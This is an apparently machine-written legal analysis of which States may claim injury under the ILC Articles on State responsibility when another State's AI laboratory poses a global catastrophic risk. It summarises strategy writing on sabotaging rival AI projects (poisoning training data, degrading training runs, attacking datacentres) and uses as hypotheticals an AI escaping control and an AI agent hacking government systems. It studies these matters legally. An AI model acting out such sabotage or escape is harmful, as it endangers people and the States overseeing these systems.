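# Who is legally injured when a State's AI program endangers every State

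## The rules on State responsibility and the question AI raises for them

State responsibility is the branch of international law that determines what a State must do to put matters right after it breaks an international obligation, and which other States may demand that it do so. The standard statement of the rules, usually known as the ILC Articles, was adopted in 2001 by the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts that writes down and develops international law. The Articles distinguish an injured State, which may claim reparation for itself, from a State that may complain only because the wrongdoer owed the duty to a group of States or to the international community. The injured State is often easy to identify, as when one State's troops invade another. It is harder to identify when a State's AI program endangers the entire world but has not yet harmed anyone,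 because no other State can point to a loss that sets it apart from the rest.

The question is practical because strategists have begun to describe a world in which States disable one another's AI projects. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and model it on nuclear deterrence. A State bidding for AI dominance must expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it is complete. The measures they describe escalate from espionage to covert sabotage, in which insiders tamper with training data or hackers quietly degrade a training run, then to open cyberattacks on the cooling or power supply of datacentres, physical attacks on the datacentres, and finally wider hostilities. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a similar scenario and adds that the threat of sabotage alone might slow development, provided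 States can see into each other's projects and reach them.

International law is notoriously vague on espionage, but most of the other acts would ordinarily be unlawful, so a State that commits them needs a justification. One possible justification is a prior breach by the target. International law sometimes allows countermeasures, which are non-forcible, otherwise unlawful acts meant to make a wrongdoing State comply with its duties. Countermeasures could cover the middle of the ladder at most, since a missile strike would need some other ground, such as self-defence. They are available only if the target has in fact broken a duty and the law entitles the responding State to respond.

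Hendrycks and colleagues describe a looser trigger. A project becomes a target as soon as any rival believes that it poses an unacceptable risk, but that belief does not make the project a breach of international law. They also give two reasons for alarm, one of which has a stronger basis in law. The first is that a State could lose control of its AI and endanger all States, which at least resembles the kinds of harm that international law already requires States to prevent. The second is that a State could keep control of a vastly superior AI and threaten the survival of its rivals. This is an objection to relative power, and it is difficult to name a rule, outside a treaty, that forbids a State from outgrowing its rivals by building better machines. A legal case for interference therefore has to rest mainly on the danger that loss of control poses to all States.

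### Three States and a laboratory

Suppose that State A hosts a private laboratory whose next system carries a 2% chance of worldwide catastrophe. The 2% is assumed so that the law can be applied to a definite figure. In a real dispute, the parties would probably contest it. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that before the first atomic test, Robert Oppenheimer asked the physicist Arthur Compton what chance of igniting the atmosphere would be acceptable, and Compton answered three in a million. They fear that governments in an AI race might accept a double-digit percentage. The assumed 2% is more than six thousand times Compton's limit and a fifth of 10%, the lowest double-digit figure.

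State B is A's rival in AI and has laboratories of its own. State C is far away and has no AI industry, so it has no race to lose and nothing of its own to hold back in exchange for restraint by A. The facts come in three versions:

- **Version 1.** There is only risk. The laboratory goes ahead, A lets it, and nothing has yet gone wrong anywhere.
- **Version 2.** An AI agent from the laboratory breaks into C's government systems. The 2% risk to everyone remains.
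- **Version 3.** A, B and C are parties to an imagined treaty that caps the size of AI training runs, and the laboratory exceeds the cap.

All three versions assume for the sake of argument that A has breached some duty. By design, the ILC Articles do not address whether it has.

### The ILC Articles and their legal weight

That silence goes back to a decision the International Law Commission made in 1969. According to the Commission's guide to its own work, it took up State responsibility in 1955, after a request from the UN General Assembly, and its first rapporteur on the subject, F. V. García-Amador, concentrated on injuries to foreigners and their property. In 1963 the Commission gave priority to the general rules of responsibility instead. In 1969, with Roberto Ago as rapporteur, it decided to study the principles that govern responsibility and to keep them strictly separate from the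 rules that place obligations on States. Three more rapporteurs followed before the Commission finished in 2001.

Lawyers call the two layers primary and secondary rules. A primary rule sets out what a State must do or refrain from doing, such as protecting foreign embassies, observing a treaty limit on emissions, or taking due care that activities on its territory do not seriously harm its neighbours. Secondary rules apply once a State has broken a primary one. They determine whose conduct counts as the State's, what excuses are available, what the wrongdoer must stop and repair, and which States may insist on it. The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001) contain only secondary rules. They can therefore apply to AI without mentioning it, but they do not determine whether A has done wrong. Because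 the Articles cover only wrongful conduct, A incurs no responsibility under them if no primary rule requires it to restrain the laboratory, however great the danger.

The Articles draw their force from customary law, the unwritten rules that arise from what States do in the belief that the law requires it, because they are not a treaty. The General Assembly only took note of the International Law Commission's text, in Resolution 56/83 of 12 December 2001. The Commission described its work as a mixture of codification and progressive development, meaning that some provisions recorded existing law in 2001 and others went beyond it. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's principal court, has since relied heavily on the Articles. Jackson and Paddeu (2026), in *Erga omnes and erga omnes partes obligations*, note that the Court's July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change found that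 the Articles "in many respects" reflect custom and relied on several provisions without much discussion of their status. Given that qualifier, a State can confidently cite the basic rule that a wrongful act entails responsibility, but if it cites one of the more contested provisions, it may still have to prove that the provision is law.

States may also agree on special consequences for breaching a particular treaty, which then displace the general rules. Some participants in the climate proceedings argued that the climate treaties had displaced the general rules in this way. Jackson and Paddeu report that the Court disagreed because it found no discernible intention of the parties to exclude those rules. By the same reasoning, the ILC Articles would still apply to the AI treaty in version 3 unless its parties had shown that they intended to exclude them.

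### When a laboratory's conduct is the State's

Under Article 2, a State commits an internationally wrongful act when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. The conduct may be an action or an omission. The International Law Commission's commentary cites the 1949 *Corfu Channel* case, in which the ICJ held Albania responsible because it knew, or must have known, of mines in its waters and did nothing to warn other States. Bad intent is generally not necessary, although particular primary rules may require it. A State also cannot use its domestic law as a defence, so the laboratory's compliance with all of A's laws does not excuse A.

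Attribution is the harder element for AI, because private companies build many of the most powerful systems. A State is generally responsible for the conduct of its organs, from the legislature to a local police force, and of those who act on its instructions or under its direction or control. It is not responsible for the conduct of private persons merely because they are its nationals or work on its territory. The International Law Commission justifies this limit as a way to confine responsibility to conduct that engages the State as an organisation, and to respect the autonomy of people who act on their own account.

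Funding a private group does not easily make a State responsible for the group's conduct, even if the group depends on the money. In its 1986 *Nicaragua* judgment, the ICJ held the United States responsible for its own support of the contras, a rebel force that it had heavily subsidised. But to hold it responsible for the contras' violations of the laws of war, the Court required proof that it had effective control over the operations in which they occurred. The contras' general dependence on American help was not enough. An appeals chamber of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal later preferred a looser test of overall control, but, as the International Law Commission noted, that case concerned individual criminal responsibility. Ownership is not enough by itself either. A State-owned company is presumed to be separate from the State unless it exercises governmental authority or the State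 uses its stake to bring about a particular result. A's laboratory would therefore probably still count as private even if it had research grants, defence contracts and a government shareholding.

If A's own officials ran the laboratory, its conduct would be A's conduct, even where staff exceeded their instructions while acting in an official capacity. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss, and oppose, a proposal from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission for a government "Manhattan Project" to build superintelligence. In an intermediate case, a ministry might direct a private company to carry out one specific training run. Article 8 would then attribute that run to the State, but not the rest of the company's business.

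In version 2, an AI agent carries out the break-in, which is a situation the drafters had no reason to consider. The commentary to Article 2 assumes that a person or group of people is behind every act or omission of a State, and an AI agent is neither. Attributing the break-in to A therefore requires tracing it to people, such as those who released the agent or failed to supervise it, and showing that they were acting for A. Attribution fails if they were employees of a private company with no instructions from the government.

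So the usual charge against A will be a failure to regulate. The idea is old. In 1923 unknown killers on Greek territory murdered the chairman and several members of an international commission marking out the Greek-Albanian border. A committee of jurists advised the League of Nations that a State is responsible for such a crime only if it neglected reasonable measures to prevent it or pursue the culprits. The International Law Commission gives the similar example of an embassy seized by private individuals. The seizure is not the host State's act, but the host is responsible if it fails to take the necessary steps to protect the embassy or regain control of it.

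The ICJ applied the same reasoning to industry in 2025. ELAW's *Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change*, an environmental law organisation's summary of the opinion, quotes a passage under which a State may be responsible for failing to exercise due diligence if it does not take the regulatory and legislative measures needed to limit the emissions of private actors under its jurisdiction. The passage concerns greenhouse gases, so applying it to AI is an argument by analogy. If the analogy holds, the case against A depends on what its ministries and legislature knew about the laboratory, what powers they had, and what they failed to do.

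### Injury without damage

A's obvious reply in version 1, that nobody has been hurt, may not be enough. The International Law Commission rejected the view that a State incurs responsibility only when its breach damages another State. Whether damage is necessary depends on the primary rule. Some rules prohibit causing actual harm, and a State does not break them until harm occurs. Others require precautions, and a State that neglects them is in breach even if no harm follows. Others require a State to do a particular thing, such as enact a uniform law under a treaty, and the State is in breach simply by failing to do it.

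The commentary gives close parallels to the treaty in version 3, including fishing in the closed season, exceeding an agreed emissions limit and taking too much water from a river. The damage from any of these may be "distant, contingent or uncertain", but States are still free to bind themselves immediately and unconditionally because they share a long-term interest. A cap on training runs would work in the same way. B and C would have to prove only that a run exceeded the cap, not that it was dangerous.

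Damage still matters for the remedy. Under Article 31, the wrongdoer must make full reparation for the injury it has caused, which includes any damage, material or moral. Moral damage can include an affront to a State's dignity. In the *Rainbow Warrior* arbitration of 1990, New Zealand had lost no money when France broke an agreement about two French agents involved in sinking a protest ship in Auckland, but the tribunal found non-material damage because the breach was an affront to the dignity and prestige of New Zealand and its highest authorities. However, the International Law Commission excludes from injury the "merely abstract concerns or general interests" of a State that the breach does not individually affect. On the facts of version 1, C's government has some difficulty showing that its growing fear of the laboratory is more than such a concern.

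### Who may invoke responsibility

A's responsibility arises at the moment of breach, whether or not anyone complains. Another State can then invoke that responsibility, by which the International Law Commission means taking relatively formal steps, such as presenting a specific claim to A or starting proceedings before an international court. C, like any other State, may denounce A's laboratory at the United Nations, make a diplomatic protest, call on A to observe the law or reserve its own rights without showing a special interest, but none of these acts amounts to invocation.

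The commentary does, however, count taking countermeasures as invocation. A State that degraded a training run in State A and defended the act as a response to A's breach would therefore be invoking A's responsibility rather than only protesting, and would need the specific entitlement that invocation requires.

Articles 42 and 48 determine who has that entitlement. Article 42 covers the injured State, broadly one whose own right the breach has denied or which the breach has particularly affected. An injured State may seek every form of redress in the Articles, including reparation for itself, and may take countermeasures within the limits the Articles set. Article 48 covers other States when the broken duty protected a collective interest. These States may demand that the wrongdoer stop and give assurances for the future, and may ask for reparation on behalf of the injured State or of those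 whom the duty was meant to benefit. They may not claim reparation for themselves, as the ICJ confirmed in the passage of its climate opinion that Jackson and Paddeu examine. The same breach can injure one State and entitle many others to act under Article 48. Whether those other States may also take countermeasures is disputed, and for a government contemplating sabotage this may be the most important difference between the two articles.

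## Which duties a dangerous AI program could breach, and to whom they are owed

Articles 42 and 48 both depend on whom the wrongdoer's duty was meant to protect. To show that it is injured, or even that it may complain as a non-injured State, C must name a rule that A has broken and show to whom A owed the duty. Proving that A's laboratory is dangerous is not enough. The same conduct may breach several duties owed to different States. The break-in in version 2, for example, could breach one duty that A owed to C alone and another that A owed to every party to a human rights treaty.

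### The duty of prevention

C's best candidate is the customary duty of prevention, because it binds A without any treaty and covers what private companies do on A's territory. The duty goes back to a dispute over a smelter at Trail, in Canada, whose fumes damaged land in the United States. In 1941 an arbitral tribunal held that no State may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another State, and it required clear and convincing evidence of the injury. Eight years later, in *Corfu Channel*, the ICJ stated the idea without reference to pollution, holding that a State must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to the rights of other States. In its climate opinion, the International Court of Justice (2025) traced the modern duty to these two rulings.

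The Court defined the duty more fully in 2010, in *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay*, a case Argentina brought over mills that Uruguay had authorised on the river between them. The Court said a State must use all the means at its disposal to keep activities on its territory from causing significant damage to another State's environment. The standard is due diligence, so a State that takes proper care does not breach the duty even if it fails to prevent the harm. Proper care requires the State to adopt suitable rules, enforce them vigilantly against public and private operators, and assess a project's environmental impact before it goes ahead if it may cause significant harm across a border.

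Those cases did not settle how likely the harm must be. The International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001), a separate text from the ILC Articles, come closest to an answer. They define a risk of significant transboundary harm to include both a high probability of significant harm and a low probability of disastrous harm. The harm may be to persons, property or the environment, and it counts as transboundary whether or not the two States share a border, so C's distance from A makes no difference. In its commentary, the International Law Commission (2001) described ultra-hazardous activities as those whose danger rarely materialises but has grave effects when it does. It chose not to attach a list of hazardous activities, partly because new technology would soon make any list out of date, so the lack of any reference to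 AI does not prevent the draft articles from applying to it.

The prevention articles are not a treaty either. The UN General Assembly took note of them, as the Commission's former rapporteur on the subject recalls in Pemmaraju (2023), *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*. But their approach to risk has lasted. In July 2025 the ICJ held that whether a risk of significant harm exists depends on the probability and severity of the harm combined. A month later the Institut de Droit International (2025), a learned society of international lawyers, included a low probability of disastrous impacts in its definition of risk to the environment beyond national jurisdiction.

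A 2% chance of worldwide catastrophe fits the Commission's definition almost exactly, because the probability is low and the harm would be disastrous. If, for illustration, the catastrophe killed one in ten of the world's roughly eight billion people, a 2% chance would correspond to an expected loss of 16 million lives. The law does not require this calculation, but it shows why a low probability alone would not put the laboratory outside the scope of the duty. The ICJ also said that the required standard of conduct becomes more demanding as the probability and seriousness of the possible harm increase.

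A has a duty to take care, which is different from a duty to ban the laboratory. The International Law Commission wrote the prevention articles for activities that international law does not prohibit. It explained that a State's failure to take precautions does not make the activity itself unlawful, though the State may be responsible for the failure. States likely to be affected may take part in managing the risk, but they cannot veto the project. C could therefore complain that A had no licensing law, never assessed the system, or never notified and consulted other governments. A is presumably a rich State with capable regulators, and the International Court of Justice endorsed the Commission's view that such States must take greater care than poorer ones.

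The answer is less clear if A has done all of this and still knowingly allows the run to go ahead at 2%. A could argue that it has weighed the risk properly and that the duty does not require zero risk. C could answer that stopping the run is an obvious means still at A's disposal. C seems to have the stronger argument if no lesser measure would reduce the danger, since the Commission preferred prevention to compensation because money often cannot restore what an accident destroys. No international court has decided this question for AI.

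In a real dispute, much would depend on whether C could prove a figure close to 2%. The ICJ called the standard of care for the climate stringent after finding that the specific character of the risk was indisputably established, and it relied heavily on the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. There is less agreement about AI. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) acknowledges that scientists have no consensus on whether AI threatens human existence. It relies instead on the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty does not justify postponing measures against serious or irreversible harm. The paper argues that this is a general principle of international law and that, together with the right to life, it obliges States to regulate AI.

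The ICJ was more guarded. It said that precaution, where applicable, guides States in determining what conduct due diligence requires. Even this version would help C, because the Court agreed that a State fails in due diligence if it disregards plausible indications of potential risk, and added that States must seek the scientific information they need. A would struggle to claim ignorance of the risk. Druzin and colleagues recall that in September 2023 the United Kingdom's deputy prime minister told the UN General Assembly that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

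Druzin and colleagues would also require developers to prove that their systems are safe, citing a 1995 dissent by the ICJ judge Christopher Weeramantry. He reasoned that the party creating a danger may hold most of the information about it. That is largely true of AI laboratories, but a dissent is weak authority for reversing the burden of proof. Druzin and colleagues also note a weaker reading of the precautionary principle, which permits States to regulate uncertain risks but does not require them to.

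Lawyers disagree on whether the duty of prevention extends beyond environmental or physical harm. The prevention articles cover only harm that an activity causes through its physical consequences, and the ICJ's recent rulings concern the environment. The *Corfu Channel* formula, however, protects the rights of other States in general. Walton (2017) applies the law on transboundary harm to low-intensity cyberattacks, and Coco and Dias (2023), in *Handle with Care*, examine due diligence obligations in the use of AI. An AI system that killed people would have physical effects, but it might cause them through software in another country's hospitals or power grid, which is quite different from fumes crossing a border.

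There is also a dispute about whether exposing others to risk is enough for a breach. In Völkerrechtsblog's 2025 symposium *The Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change*, Jutta Brunnée explains that *Pulp Mills* and a later pair of cases between Costa Rica and Nicaragua appeared to require actual harm. She reads the 2025 opinion as correcting this impression, because the Court accepted that a failure to protect the climate may be wrongful even if it causes no harm. Version 1 depends on that reading and on extending it to AI.

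A owes the duty at least to the States that the harm could reach. The Trail smelter's harm reached one neighbour, but a worldwide catastrophe would reach every other State, including B and C. It is a separate question whether A also owes the duty to the international community as a whole, as the ICJ held for the climate.

### Sovereignty and non-intervention

The duty to respect sovereignty is much clearer about who is owed it. A owes it to each other State, so if A hacked into C's government systems, it would be responsible to C alone. But this duty concerns A's own conduct, so if the agent in version 2 escaped from a private laboratory, C would have to rely on the duty of prevention. Governments also disagree about whether a remote intrusion that does no damage violates sovereignty. The United Kingdom, for example, denies that there is a separate rule against violating sovereignty through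 cyber operations.

The related rule against intervention is narrower. *Attacking Big Data*, an essay from the Lieber Institute, a centre on the law of war at the West Point military academy, explains that the ICJ requires both an act of coercion and a target within the matters that international law leaves each State to decide for itself. An agent that copies C's files while doing another task coerces nobody. Version 1 is even further from breaching the rule, because nothing from A has entered C.

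The essay considers the opposite situation, in which one State sabotages another's AI by corrupting its data. State A, whose program creates the danger, has the same protection as every other State. If State B tampered with a training run at A's laboratory, A's complaint about sovereignty might well be simpler than B's complaint about the danger.

### Weapons treaties

Weapons treaties contain firm prohibitions, but these apply only to particular weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids its parties to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological agents and toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. Each party must also prohibit and prevent such work on its territory. The parties owe these duties to one another. A would be in breach if its military used an AI system to develop a pathogen as a weapon, and could be in breach if it tolerated a private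 group doing so. But a general-purpose model is not a biological agent, even if it could help someone make one. The Convention therefore covers one way an AI program could lead to disaster, but largely does not address the 2% risk from loss of control.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty would be hard to apply to a dangerous AI program. Its nuclear-armed parties undertake not to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to "any recipient whatsoever". A lawyer might argue that an AI system with authority to launch missiles is such a recipient, but this reading would be strained, since the rest of the clause concerns helping other States to acquire the weapons. Even on that reading, the clause would not apply to a civilian laboratory. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty that would forbid its parties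 to develop superintelligence, but no State is bound by it.

### Human rights treaties

Human rights law comes closer to covering the danger in version 1, because the right to life can require States to act before anyone has died. Druzin and colleagues rely on General Comment 36, a 2019 interpretation of that right by the committee that monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. According to the committee, States must exercise due diligence against reasonably foreseeable threats to life, and may breach this duty even if nobody dies. In *Daniel Billy v. Australia*, the committee considered dangers from sea level rise ten to fifteen years ahead. Druzin and colleagues infer that the duty also covers grave but uncertain threats from AI, whether a State or a company develops it. International human rights law does not yet bind companies directly, but it requires States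 to protect people from them.

The case law of the European Court of Human Rights supports this argument less than its proponents suggest. The court has required States to protect life from dangerous activities, such as a waste site and a reservoir near people's homes, but in those cases an explosion and a flood had already occurred. In *Balmer-Schafroth v. Switzerland* (1997), neighbours challenged the renewal of a power station's operating licence, and the court found that they had not shown a specific, grave and imminent danger to themselves. A 2% chance of an AI disaster at an unknown date is closer to the power station case than to the waste site case, although the possible harm is far greater.

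The wider difficulty is geographical, because A owes its duties under these treaties to people within its jurisdiction and, as a matter of treaty law, to the other parties. Its own citizens face the same 2% risk as everyone else, so the plainest breach of the right to life may be the one A commits against them. Druzin and colleagues cite a 2017 opinion of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights that could extend the duties to people in C. Under that opinion, a State may be responsible for significant damage to people abroad from activities on its territory. The ICJ has not gone so far. Jamali points out in *Caution and Silence* that the ICJ's climate opinion avoided clarifying whether human rights obligations apply beyond national borders.

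*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) makes a broader claim, that international law already gives people a right to protection by governments from catastrophic AI harm. It relies partly on the absolute prohibition of genocide, but genocide requires an intent to destroy a protected group. A State that carelessly tolerates a dangerous experiment has no such intent, and it is doubtful that an AI system escaping human control could supply it. The right to life is the sounder basis, subject to the limits already described.

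### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is the first legally binding international treaty on AI. It is meant to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and it is open to States outside Europe. It had 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, when Albania signed on 15 June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). But the only ratification so far is the European Union's, which the Council of Europe announced on 15 May 2026. As of 23 October 2026, the Dutch government's treaty database gave no date of entry into force (*Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*).

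The Convention needs five ratifications, including three by members of the Council of Europe, and then three months before it can enter into force, as the auditing firm BABL AI explains in *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. The European Union is not a member of the Council, so all three of those ratifications are still missing. Until the Convention enters into force, a State that has signed it is at most obliged not to defeat its object and purpose.

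The Convention's entry into force would help C little. Under Article 3, a party need not apply the Convention to activities that protect its national security interests, provided that it conducts them consistently with applicable international law. The Convention does not cover national defence, and it covers research on systems not yet available for use only if testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A could invoke these exceptions by describing its laboratory as a strategic asset or by saying that the dangerous model is still in development.

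Parties may also choose whether to apply the Convention's principles to private companies or address the risks by other appropriate measures. The European Union has declared that it will apply the principles through its AI Act, while Ukraine has chosen other measures. Druzin and colleagues note that the Convention does not specifically address extinction. The Convention requires parties to assess the need for a moratorium or ban on uses of AI incompatible with human rights, but not to impose one.

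### Political commitments

Recent political commitments address the danger more directly but do not create duties that C could invoke. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. No other State signed it. *'Robust Internal Control'* (NDTV Profit, 2026) reported that the accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, although Trump called it morally binding. A government can sometimes bind itself without a treaty. In 1974 the ICJ held that France was legally bound by its public statements that it would end atmospheric nuclear tests. But the government must intend to be legally bound, and the accord's voluntary, unenforceable status suggests that the United States did not.

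The United States and China announced their own arrangement on 25 September 2026, with plans for talks and a channel for AI incidents (Axios, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). An undertaking to talk does not require either government to restrain a laboratory. Even if part of the arrangement were legally binding, the two governments would owe it to each other, and C could not rely on it unless they had intended to give rights to other States.

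Such commitments may still matter indirectly. In its climate opinion, the International Court of Justice accepted that the standards relevant to due diligence may come from both binding and non-binding norms. If leading developers accept outside auditors, C can argue that a careful government would require at least as much of A's laboratory. The accord would then be evidence of what the duty of prevention requires, and A's breach would be of that duty rather than of the accord.

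The table assumes that A is a party to the main weapons and human rights treaties.

| Duty | To whom A owes it | Does it bind A today? |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention of significant transboundary harm | States that the harm could reach; possibly the international community as a whole | Yes, under customary law, but its application to AI is unsettled |
| Respect for sovereignty and non-intervention | The State that the intrusion or coercion targets | Yes, for conduct attributable to A |
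| Biological Weapons Convention | The other parties | Yes, but only for biological weapons |
| Right to life under human rights treaties | People within A's jurisdiction and the other parties | Yes, but its reach to people abroad is unsettled |
| Council of Europe AI convention | The other parties, once it is in force | No |
| White House accord and US–China dialogue | No third State | No, even if A is the United States or China, as regards a duty that C could invoke |
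| Cap on training runs (version 3) | The other parties to the imagined treaty | Only in version 3 |

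## When one State is injured by a breach

Under Article 42 of the International Law Commission's articles on State responsibility, a State can be injured on its own in two ways. Under Article 42(a), State C is injured if State A owed the broken duty to C individually. Under Article 42(b)(i), C is injured if A owed the duty to a group of States or to the international community as a whole, and the breach "specially affects" C. Article 42(b)(ii) covers interdependent obligations, whose breach injures all the other States to which they are owed.

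A treaty between two States creates the simplest individual duty. If A had agreed with C alone not to train a certain kind of system, C would be injured as soon as A broke the agreement, even if C lost nothing. The Commission gives other examples, including a binding promise that one State makes to another and an international judgment in one State's favour. A treaty with many parties can also contain individual duties. Almost every State has joined the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, but the host State's duty to protect a particular embassy is owed to the State that sent the diplomats. Lawyers call such a treaty a bundle of bilateral relations. Customary rules can also create individual duties, for instance between States that share a river.

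Other States may have good reason to care about the breach of a duty owed to only one State. When Iran took part in detaining American diplomats in Tehran, the ICJ drew the attention of the whole international community to the damage such events could do. The United States was still the injured State, and other governments' general interest in the safety of diplomats did not give them the same rights.

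The Commission illustrates Article 42(b)(i) with pollution of the high seas in breach of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. All parties to the Convention have an interest in a clean ocean, but if toxic residues reach the beaches of one or more coastal States, or force them to close their fisheries, those States count as injured. The other parties may complain only as non-injured States.

The Commission did not define the kind or amount of harm that makes an effect special, leaving this to be judged case by case in light of the facts and the purpose of the duty. But it required that the breach affect the State in a way that distinguishes it from the generality of States to which the wrongdoer owes the duty.

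### Whether a worldwide risk can single out a State

That condition is the main obstacle for C in version 1, where the laboratory has harmed nobody. The argument against C has three steps:

1. A breach specially affects a State only if it distinguishes that State from the generality of States to which A owes the duty.
2. A worldwide catastrophe threatens every State.
3. A's failure to control the risk therefore specially affects none of them.

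This result seems perverse, because a spill that closes one State's fisheries produces an injured State while negligence that endangers all of humanity does not. But that alone does not help C, because the Articles provide for shared interests separately, in Article 48. C has to dispute one of the premises or rely on something other than Article 42(b)(i).

C cannot do much about the need for a contrast with other States, since the Commission stated it so plainly. But C can point out that it does not have to be the only victim. Article 46 recognises that one breach may injure several States, and the commentary on special effect mentions "one State or … a small number of States", though the Commission gave no upper limit for a small number. Some States must still be less affected, for comparison. If A's breach affected 30 States much more than the others, those 30 might all be injured, but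 there would be no contrast if it affected every State alike.

The duty also determines which States C is compared with. If A has broken a customary duty owed to the whole world, C must show that the breach affected it differently from other States in general. In version 3, C is compared only with the other parties to the treaty on training runs. If A, B and C were the only parties, C would only need to show that the breach affected it differently from B.

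A catastrophe may threaten every State, but not necessarily equally. B, as A's military rival, could argue that it has more to fear than a distant State with no AI industry. But if B means that A would use the system against it, B is objecting to A's power, whereas the duty of prevention concerns harm that escapes A's control. The duty's purpose helps determine whether an effect is special, and B has no obvious reason to claim that it is more exposed than C to a system that nobody controls.

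Dependence on A's technology is a better ground. If C's hospitals and power grid ran on the laboratory's models while most other States used different suppliers, a failure at the laboratory would harm C sooner and more severely, much as polluted water harms a State that depends on fishing. A would answer that this describes a lesser accident, such as an outage or a corrupted update. In a catastrophe that destroyed civilisation everywhere, it would hardly matter which States had bought the software. And if a hundred governments depended on the same models, C would again be only one of many States affected in the same way.

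C might do better by pointing to a loss it has already suffered. The Commission treated the closure of a fishery as a special effect, and a government can close a fishery before anyone falls ill. C could likewise disconnect its hospitals from the laboratory's systems as a precaution and present the cost as an effect of A's breach. A would reply that C chose to incur the cost and that its fear was exaggerated. A tribunal would then have to decide whether the precaution was reasonable, which is a more familiar task than deciding how the world might end. C would also have to show that its position differed from that of other customers.

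A State may also be special because it cannot defend itself. A catastrophe might kill one person in ten worldwide but three in ten in C, which has few doctors and no capacity to secure its networks. At a 2% probability, the expected loss would be 0.2% of the world's population and 0.6% of C's, so C's exposure would be three times the average. These numbers are invented, but such a difference is plausible if the danger is an engineered disease, and much less plausible if it is human extinction. C would therefore have to prove which disaster it feared, as well as how likely it was.

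In the climate proceedings, the ICJ could have said when greater vulnerability makes a State specially affected. The General Assembly had asked about the legal consequences for injured, specially affected and particularly vulnerable States, and had singled out small island developing States. *Open the Floodgates* (Urs 2025) and Judge Yusuf both criticise the Court for not considering when such States might meet the test in Article 42(b)(i). The omission is unhelpful to C. Small islands can support their case with measurements of land height and sea level, and even they did not obtain a ruling that they are specially affected. A claim based on predictions about an unbuilt AI system would start from a weaker position.

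Urs goes further and suggests that a breach harming the global commons might injure every State to which the duty is owed. If she is right, C could be injured without being affected differently from other States. The wording of the commentary makes that result hard to reach under Article 42(b)(i), but it might be possible under Article 42(a).

### A separate duty to each threatened State

Article 42(a) does not require an injured State to be affected differently from other States. If A owes the duty of prevention separately to each State that the harm could reach, a worldwide risk creates 192 individual duties, one to each of the other members of the United Nations. A's failure would breach them all, and C would be injured no matter how many other States were in the same position.

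The International Law Commission's prevention articles give this argument some support. They cover only harm in the territory of another State or in other places under its jurisdiction or control, and do not extend to the high seas (Institut de Droit International, 2023). They also require the State that hosts a hazardous activity to notify and consult the States likely to be affected. A duty to consult C about danger to C's territory seems to be owed to C individually.

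A would answer that its supervision of the laboratory cannot be divided in this way. The United Nations text distinguishes individual duties from those that a State performs towards all the parties at the same time, without differentiating between them. A can guard C's embassy and neglect B's, but the same laboratory safeguards protect everyone, so A cannot supervise the laboratory for C's benefit alone.

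The Trail smelter case weakens this reply. The smelter would have needed the same controls however many countries its fumes had reached, and the United States still had a claim of its own. The ICJ classified the duty to protect the climate as one owed to the whole international community, but A could owe a duty both to C individually and to the community, because the Commission said that Articles 42 and 48 are not mutually exclusive.

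There are two better reasons for doubt. The United States had suffered damage from the fumes, whereas C in version 1 has only been exposed to a risk. And if exposure were enough, every government could claim reparation for itself and consider countermeasures against A on its own account. A court might well hesitate to produce that result by reclassifying the duty. The argument for an individual duty is still C's best route to injured status in version 1, because C would not have to prove that it is special, but the ICJ has not decided the point.

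### The Nuclear Tests cases

The ICJ nearly had to decide a similar question in 1974. France had been testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere at Mururoa, an atoll in the South Pacific about 6,000 kilometres from the Australian mainland, and the fallout spread far beyond the region. Australia and New Zealand each brought a case against France in May 1973. France denied that the Court had jurisdiction and did not appear.

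One of the three rights Australia relied on was the right of every State to be free from atmospheric nuclear tests by any country. Australia argued that a customary ban had developed since the 1950s, and cited the hostility of world opinion, protests by many governments and the 1963 treaty against such tests, which about 106 States had joined. On this theory, Australia was in the same position as every other State.

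Australia also claimed that the fallout that had landed on its territory without its consent violated its sovereignty, whether or not anyone fell ill. It asserted a right to decide what happened within its borders, including whether Australians "shall be exposed to radiation from artificial sources", as quoted in the *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Ignacio-Pinto*, written against the Court's interim order of 1973. A government could make much the same claim about a foreign laboratory that exposes its people to a 2% risk of catastrophe.

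In its remaining claim, Australia objected to interference with ships and aircraft on the high seas and to radioactive pollution there. All States share the freedoms of the high seas, but Australia added that its position in the South Pacific gave it a special interest in navigation, overflight and fishing in that region. This was roughly the argument that Article 42(b)(i) would require when the Commission completed the Articles 27 years later.

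New Zealand made a similar case and also complained of the apprehension and anxiety that the fallout caused its people. Australia, too, referred to psychological injury. In version 1, fear is almost the only present effect that C could show, so a ruling on this point would have been useful.

On 22 June 1973 the ICJ ordered Australia and France not to aggravate the dispute and told France to avoid tests that deposited fallout on Australian territory. That second instruction matched Australia's territorial claim, but did not cover the high seas or the right that Australia said it shared with every other State. An interim order does not settle the merits, but the judges evidently found the territorial interest the easiest to protect. France carried out further tests in 1973 and 1974.

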